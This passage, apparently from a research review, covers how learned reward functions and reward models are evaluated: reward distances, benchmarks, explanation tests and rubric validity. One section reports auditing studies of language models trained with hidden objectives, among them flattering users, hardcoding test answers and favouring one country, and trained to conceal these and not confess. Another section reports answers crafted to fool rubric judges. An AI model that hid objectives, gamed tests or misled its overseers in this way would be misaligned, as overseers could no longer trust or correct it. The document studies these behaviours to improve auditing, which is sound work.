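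The test used a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire. Wehner and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that did badly in Gleave and colleagues' maze, to learn a reward from 1,000 expert runs. They then generated explanations with the tree search, with a simpler method that departs from the original run three times and then follows the policy, and at random.

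| | Tree search | Simpler method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Average length (steps) | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.9 | 5.5 | 0.04 |

The researchers trained networks on 800 explanations from each method. Each network received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as its average distance from an object, and learned to predict the average rewards and the difference between them. The researchers then measured the correlation between the network's predictions and the actual rewards in explanations not used in training. Networks trained on the tree search's explanations did best, and those trained on random ones did much worse.

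No correlation exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest several causes, including too few examples, information lost in the 46 features and noise in the reward itself. The comparison may also overstate how well the two search methods did. The test set mixed explanations from all three methods, and both searches tend to choose short trajectories from early in a run, so the training examples from each resembled the test examples from the other.

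Testing explanations on a network instead of a person misses much of what makes an explanation good. A person who spent one minute on each of the 800 explanations would need more than 13 hours. A network can also weigh dozens of features at once. This probably explains why giving sparsity more weight hardly helped the network and sometimes hurt it. The best set of weights gave sparsity a high weight, but Wehner and colleagues think this could be a fluke. They expect short explanations to help people for reasons that tests on a network can't detect.

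More importantly, the network has no information about what the reward should be, so it could get a perfect score by learning to predict a reward for leaving people in the fire. A person reads an explanation to compare the reward with what they want, which is how they find flaws. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown their explanations inform people, and they recommend a user study.

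### When two measures of importance agree

In 2019, Russell and Santos proposed a way to check explanations without having a person or a second network learn from them. As Michaud and colleagues describe it, they fitted a decision tree to a reward function. The tree predicts the reward by applying a series of simple tests to the state. They then ranked the features both globally and locally. The global ranking used *Gini importance*, which adds up how much the tests on each feature help to sort the outcomes across all the data. The local ranking used *LIME*, which makes small changes to one input and fits a simple formula to the results to show what mattered in that case. Russell and Santos argued that if the two rankings were well correlated, one could trust the features as an explanation of the reward.

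Michaud and colleagues object that the original reward function may have faults that a simplified model doesn't capture. Suppose a learned reward gives 10 for the desk and 6 for the locker, but by mistake gives 50 for either when the fire door is propped open. If the door was open in only 3 of 10,000 recorded steps, a small tree will probably never split on it. Both measures, calculated on that tree, would rank the destination as the most important feature and give the door no importance. The measures would agree perfectly even though a robot trained on the reward would learn to prop the door open.

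Checking whether local and global rankings of feature importance agree can also lead a tester to reject a sound explanation. A feature may matter a great deal in a few states and not at all elsewhere, so it would correctly have high local importance in those states and low global importance. Agreement between the rankings shows that one list of features describes the tree well in most states. To find out whether the tree describes the reward, a tester has to compare the outputs of the two directly, preferably on states that a policy trained on the reward would visit.

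### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Testers who put a flaw into a system themselves know what investigators should find. They can give the system to investigators who haven't been told about the flaw and count how many find it.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found the hidden objective. This shows that such an objective can be found, but four teams are too few to estimate how often, since a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The organisers also can't repeat the exercise with the same people, because they now know the answer.

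Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. Their benchmark has 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or writing programs that pass a problem's tests by including the answers instead of solving the problem. The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on example conversations or on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which explicitly penalised confessions.

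These flaws are in policies, not reward functions, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models. But some of the tools tested, including sparse autoencoders, are also used on reward models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

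| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
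| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs for the tool. None of the three best tools examines the model's internals or explains how the model works, so a tool can find flaws without providing a faithful explanation.

A relevant explanation can also fail to help. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator didn't follow this clue and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve. A low score can therefore be the investigator's fault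 rather than the tool's.

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a large difference in one case. They raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 on models that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation and had the weaker training against confession. Three other tools raised it to 14 or 15 on these models.

The scoring is generous because it doesn't penalise the nine or more wrong guesses out of ten, though a developer who received the same ten guesses about a real system wouldn't know which one to believe. It is also harsh, because an investigator who reported one of the original language model's own quirks instead of the planted behaviour would get no credit.

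### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. In the second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points.

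Some tools seem to work by recovering traces of the training that planted a behaviour. With a helper, having the model continue plain text succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this tool matches the format of the training data. Other models were trained to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. When the investigator had such a model write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked there. A flaw that emerged from ordinary training might leave no such traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, and they accept that this may make planted behaviours easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

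Planted flaws are also easy to describe, because the judge has to compare them with the investigator's guesses. Unlike a reward model's preference for long answers, the noise that Jenner and Gleave found in learned rewards can't be described in a sentence. In another respect, planted flaws may be harder to find, because the models had extra training not to disclose them, which reward models don't normally get.

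Natural flaws would be more realistic, but we have no complete list of them to check an explanation against. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps and hand-made inputs to find one in their grid network, which had learned to reward the absence of a goal. This was a success for both methods, but it doesn't give us a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

Researchers have also put flaws into rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a flawed reward called Mirage, and Malik and colleagues trained reward models on reversed preferences, but they used these to test distances and benchmarks rather than explanations. To test explanations in a similar way, researchers could show people explanations of flawed and sound rewards without saying which was which, then count the flaws people missed and the false alarms they raised.

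## Why is there no agreed standard, and what would one need?

Kuhn's term *pre-paradigmatic* describes a field without a shared achievement to build on. People who work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, sometimes apply it to their whole field. It is easier to check whether the term fits the narrower topic of evaluating learned rewards.

Whether the evaluation of learned rewards has a common standard depends less on how many measures exist than on whether researchers who use different measures check them against one another. Physicists have many kinds of thermometer, but they calibrate them against each other and know why the readings differ.

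### Separate groups with separate yardsticks

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) shows that two groups of researchers do nearly the same job but work mostly separately. One group builds reward models, and the other builds *evaluation metrics*, which are programs that score machine-written text such as translations and summaries.

Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keyword. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers stayed within their own field. The keywords are crude; those for reward-model research include "policy" and "reinforcement", so a citation of any reinforcement learning algorithm raises the 40% figure. But the low rate of citation between the fields is hard to dismiss.

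The separation can lead researchers to overlook existing methods that partly solve their problem. On one benchmark, reward models struggled to pick the better of two similar translations. The benchmark's paper concluded that the task needed more sophisticated methods, but it hadn't tested a translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, on the same pairs. From English into Chinese it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so it is not a general replacement.

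There is a similar gap between reward distances and preference benchmarks. The studies that introduced EPIC and STARC don't report pairwise accuracy, and RewardBench 2 doesn't report distances, so their results don't show whether a reward model that does well on one kind of test would do well on the other.

### The case that one problem is solved

Skalse and colleagues would object that a standard does exist for small, fully specified problems. They describe their work as "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions, because any distance with the same guarantees must agree with theirs up to constant factors.

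Some later theory does use it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adopts a STARC distance and explains why it rejects EPIC. S'-redistribution, which doesn't affect behaviour in a fixed environment, can turn any reward into two others whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. An algorithm that learns only from behaviour can't distinguish these two, so whatever reward it returns will be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. No such algorithm could therefore have a useful guarantee measured by EPIC.

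This is a good argument but weak evidence of agreement, because the paper shares two authors with STARC. Other researchers have continued to use EPIC, rank whole trajectories or propose new distances. The theorems also assume finite sets of states and actions, a single agent and a known true reward. Skalse and colleagues list continuous and multi-agent environments as future work.

The field as a whole therefore seems "pre-paradigmatic". The term fits less well for comparing two known rewards in a known environment, where researchers at least agree on what a good answer would look like. Most of the money and effort now goes into language models, and researchers have hardly extended the theory to them.

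### Why reward distances are little used for language models

The most obvious obstacle is that a learned reward function's distance from the true reward can't be measured unless the true reward is known. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances for datasets that contain true rewards, but human preference datasets don't contain them.

Another problem is the number of possible outputs. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers. A tester can use only a tiny sample of them, and a different sample might give a different distance.

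The distances also have less to offer here. EPIC and STARC do most of their work in removing potential shaping from tasks with many steps, but a reward model usually scores one finished answer. Yang and colleagues accordingly treat common training on mathematics and code as a task with a single step. If the prompt x is the starting state and the answer y is an action that ends the task, the final state has a potential of 0, and shaping adds

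γ × 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x).

This is just a constant for each prompt, the same constant that preference data can't determine. Value-Adjusted Levelling, the simplest STARC formula, then becomes

c(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − (average score of policy π's answers to x).

In the earlier example about recipes and tax advice, one reward model gave the four answers scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3, and the other gave them 7, 6, 4 and 3. The raw scores have a correlation of −0.71, as if the models had nearly opposite preferences. Subtracting the average for each prompt turns both lists into 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, so the distance between them is 0.

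A reward distance for language models can be computed in a few lines of code, but it is little more than a correlation between centred scores. The full formulas would be more useful for agents that act over many steps and receive rewards along the way.

### Work that comes close

No published study seems to apply EPIC or a STARC distance to a reward model for text. The closest use of EPIC is in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where the reward model scores images. The user describes a goal in words, and the reward is a score from the model CLIP for how well an image of the scene matches the description. Each task has a definite goal, so a true reward exists. It depends only on the state the agent reaches, so EPIC's canonical form just subtracts a constant, and the distance follows from the correlation between the raw scores.

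Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a different kind of distance to compare reward models for text. They ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected new comparisons from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, which stood in for people, and retrained the reward model. They standardised the scores of the learned and gold models so that rewards that order policies the same way count as equal. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the two sets of scores. The MMD is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and positive if the distributions differ anywhere, including among the highest scores.

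Over the rounds, the average learned and gold scores moved closer together. But within each round, the MMD rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round. The averages showed only part of this mismatch.

A distribution of scores doesn't record which answer received which score. If one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1, their distributions are identical even though their preferences are opposite. The correlation between their scores is −1, the lowest possible value, so it makes sense to report correlations as well as distributions.

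*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supplies a bound like those for EPIC and STARC. Let w_r(y) be how many times likelier a language model is to write answer y after training on reward r than before. The resulting gain in true reward, Δ(r), equals the covariance between w_r and the true reward r\* over the original model's answers. For two reward models r and s, it follows that

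|Δ(r) − Δ(s)| = |Cov(r\*, w_r − w_s)| ≤ SD(r\*) × SD(w_r − w_s),

where SD is the standard deviation. The paper then limits the last factor to a constant times the root mean square difference between r and s on the original model's answers.

The constant is finite for any language model with a finite vocabulary and a limit on length, but the coverage problem can make it enormous. Suppose r and s score every answer 0, except that r gives 10 to a piece of gibberish that the original model writes once in a million answers. The root mean square difference is only √(10² × 10⁻⁶) = 0.01. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the best policy for r multiplies the probability of the gibberish by e²⁰, about 485 million, before rescaling, and so writes it 99.8% of the time. The best policy for s is still the original model.

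### What test theory asks of a measure

Psychologists and educational testers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. To judge a test, they ask several questions that apply equally well to a measure of rewards.

*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when somebody repeats it or changes something that shouldn't matter. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, EPIC was more reliable than NPEC because EPIC's results depended less on the coverage distribution.

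*Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same thing. RewardBench 2 and the human votes in PPE are both meant to measure the quality of a reward model, but among normally trained models their scores were only loosely related. Either they measure different things or at least one measures its target badly.

Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence of accuracy when they are likely to make the same mistakes. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, but the models he tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. At those rates, both models differed from the human label on more than a fifth of the summaries. If their errors were independent, that share would be less than a tenth. Some of the labels are probably wrong, since human raters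 agreed with each other only 73% of the time, but the two models' agreement still doesn't prove that they are accurate.

A measure has *predictive validity* if it forecasts a later result that people care about. RewardBench 2 predicted results for best-of-16 selection but not for training with PPO. Because a benchmark can be valid for one use and not another, calling it "valid" means little without naming the use.

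Reliability also limits the correlation that anyone can observe. In classical test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure × reliability of outcome).

If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and the training outcome has a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between them will appear as a correlation of 0.63. The nine matched reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment produced almost equally good policies. If repeated training runs vary by about as much as those policies differed, no benchmark could predict the policies' order. Researchers who report a weak correlation should therefore also report how much the outcome varies between runs.

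### Rubrics as measuring instruments

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to *rubrics*, written lists of criteria that a language model uses to judge answers. It treats a rubric as a specification for a measurement, so the same judge with a different rubric counts as a different instrument. For example, a judge whose rubric asks only for answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear" might reward a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return policy when the real limit is 30 days.

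They compared rubrics from five existing methods and their own on four properties: whether the criteria are well formed, whether judgements are reliable, whether they fit human preferences, and whether the rubric is hard to exploit. To test how hard a rubric is to exploit, they gave a language model a criterion and had it write answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 10. Another model, the verifier, classified each answer as a genuine success or an exploit without access to the score or the strategy. The *verified fool rate* is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and that the verifier classified as exploits.

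None of the six methods did best on every measure. Rubrics from AgentEval produced the most agreement between judges, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Rubrics from Auto-Rubric produced the least agreement, 0.32, but they were the hardest to fool, with a fool rate of 30%, and predicted human preferences best, at 68.7%. Across the six methods, the correlation between agreement and the fool rate is 0.42, so rubrics that produced more agreement were, if anything, easier to fool. Six methods are too few to establish a trend, but they show that agreement doesn't guarantee robustness.

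Auto-Rubric's result may be less impressive than it looks, because on one dataset only 3% of its 20 criteria (less than one criterion) applied to a typical prompt.

Roy and colleagues then rewrote their own criteria, for instance by adding clauses about what not to reward. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed (0.531 to 0.519). They describe the fool rate as a lower bound, because a stronger attacker might find more exploits. But it could also be too high, since human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the verifier reported. More importantly, their tests cover reliability and exploitability but not predictive validity for training, because they left the use of rubrics as a training signal to future work.

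### Testing without a true answer

Economists have a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes evaluating language models with the tests that economists developed for these *stated-preference* surveys. The proposal relies mainly on tests of *theoretical validity*, which check whether answers change when they should and stay the same otherwise.

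Researchers gave six language models a published survey about water quality and asked each to advise a household on how to vote on proposed policies. The policies differed in the water quality improvement, the region covered and the annual tax, which ranged from $20 to $3,000. Nobody knows the right price, but economic theory predicts that support should fall as the tax rises, and that a policy should be worth at least as much as any smaller policy it includes.

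For a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the cost was $3,000 a year for five years. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o placed a lower value on the whole region than on the local area within it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every theoretical test that could be scored, yet their valuations were about four and six times as high as people's, respectively. Alexander and Kling rightly conclude that passing these tests shows that a model's valuations are coherent, but not that they are correct.

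The results also show why a set of tests has to include changes that should move the score as well as changes that shouldn't. Haiku failed the price test completely but violated the rule about larger and smaller improvements only once, because a model that nearly always votes yes has few chances to give inconsistent answers. Similarly, a reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass any test of whether paraphrasing changes its rankings. RM-Bench and reWordBench, which change the facts and the wording of answers, already supply examples of both kinds of change.

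### What each measure needs and misses

The table compares the main ways of judging a learned reward. A "stand-in" is a trusted reward, such as a gold model, used in place of the true one.

| Measure | True reward? | Environment? | Trained policy? | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | No, if people judge the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Wrong rewards for outcomes the policy never reaches |
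| EPIC | Yes, or a stand-in | No | No | Errors on steps outside the coverage distribution |
| DARD | Yes, or a stand-in | A model of it | No | Errors on steps outside the coverage distribution |
| STARC with VAL | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes, to sample from | No, any fixed policy will do | Errors that matter only after the environment changes |
| SRRD | Yes, or a stand-in | A record of steps | No | Errors on steps missing from the record |
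| Pairwise accuracy | No, but labelled pairs | No | No | Rare answers with scores far too high, and mistakes the labellers share |
| Optimisation against a gold model | A stand-in | For text, only prompts | Yes, except for best-of-n | Errors that the learned and gold models share |
| Reward variance | No | For text, only prompts | The policy before training | Wrong rankings of any kind |
| Changes of style or wording | No, but pairs with a known order | No | No | Reliance on cues that nobody thought to change |
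| Checks of written reasons | No, but reference reasons | No | No | Good reasons that didn't produce the verdict |
| Sparse autoencoder features | No | No | No | Whatever the features leave unexplained |

Most measures that avoid the true reward rely on human labels or another model instead, and inherit their mistakes.

### What a standard would have to specify

Gehrmann warns that a single leaderboard, the easiest standard to adopt, could create a monoculture in which developers optimise for a few benchmarks. He also points out that a reward model often reflects one organisation's policies, such as which requests to refuse, so a general benchmark may penalise it for doing what its developers want.

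Common reporting rules would avoid much of this. Developers could keep their own tests, but they would have to state the reward's intended use, describe the answers or steps they tested it on, and show how much the result changes when they repeat the test. For a reward meant for training, they would also report what happened to a policy optimised on it, as judged by people or a model that had no part in producing the reward. They should report results for the weakest category next to the average, because Frick and colleagues (cited by Gehrmann) found that pessimistic scores predicted the performance of trained models better than averages did.

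Such rules wouldn't show which measures deserve trust. To find out, researchers would have to calculate many measures on the same reward models, train several policies on each model, and see which measures predicted the policies' results. Experiments with a gold model are the natural place to start, because the gold model supplies the true reward needed to calculate the distances and can label as many answers as the accuracy tests require. Some of the reward models should contain deliberate, systematic faults as well as random noise, and the people running the tests shouldn't know which ones.
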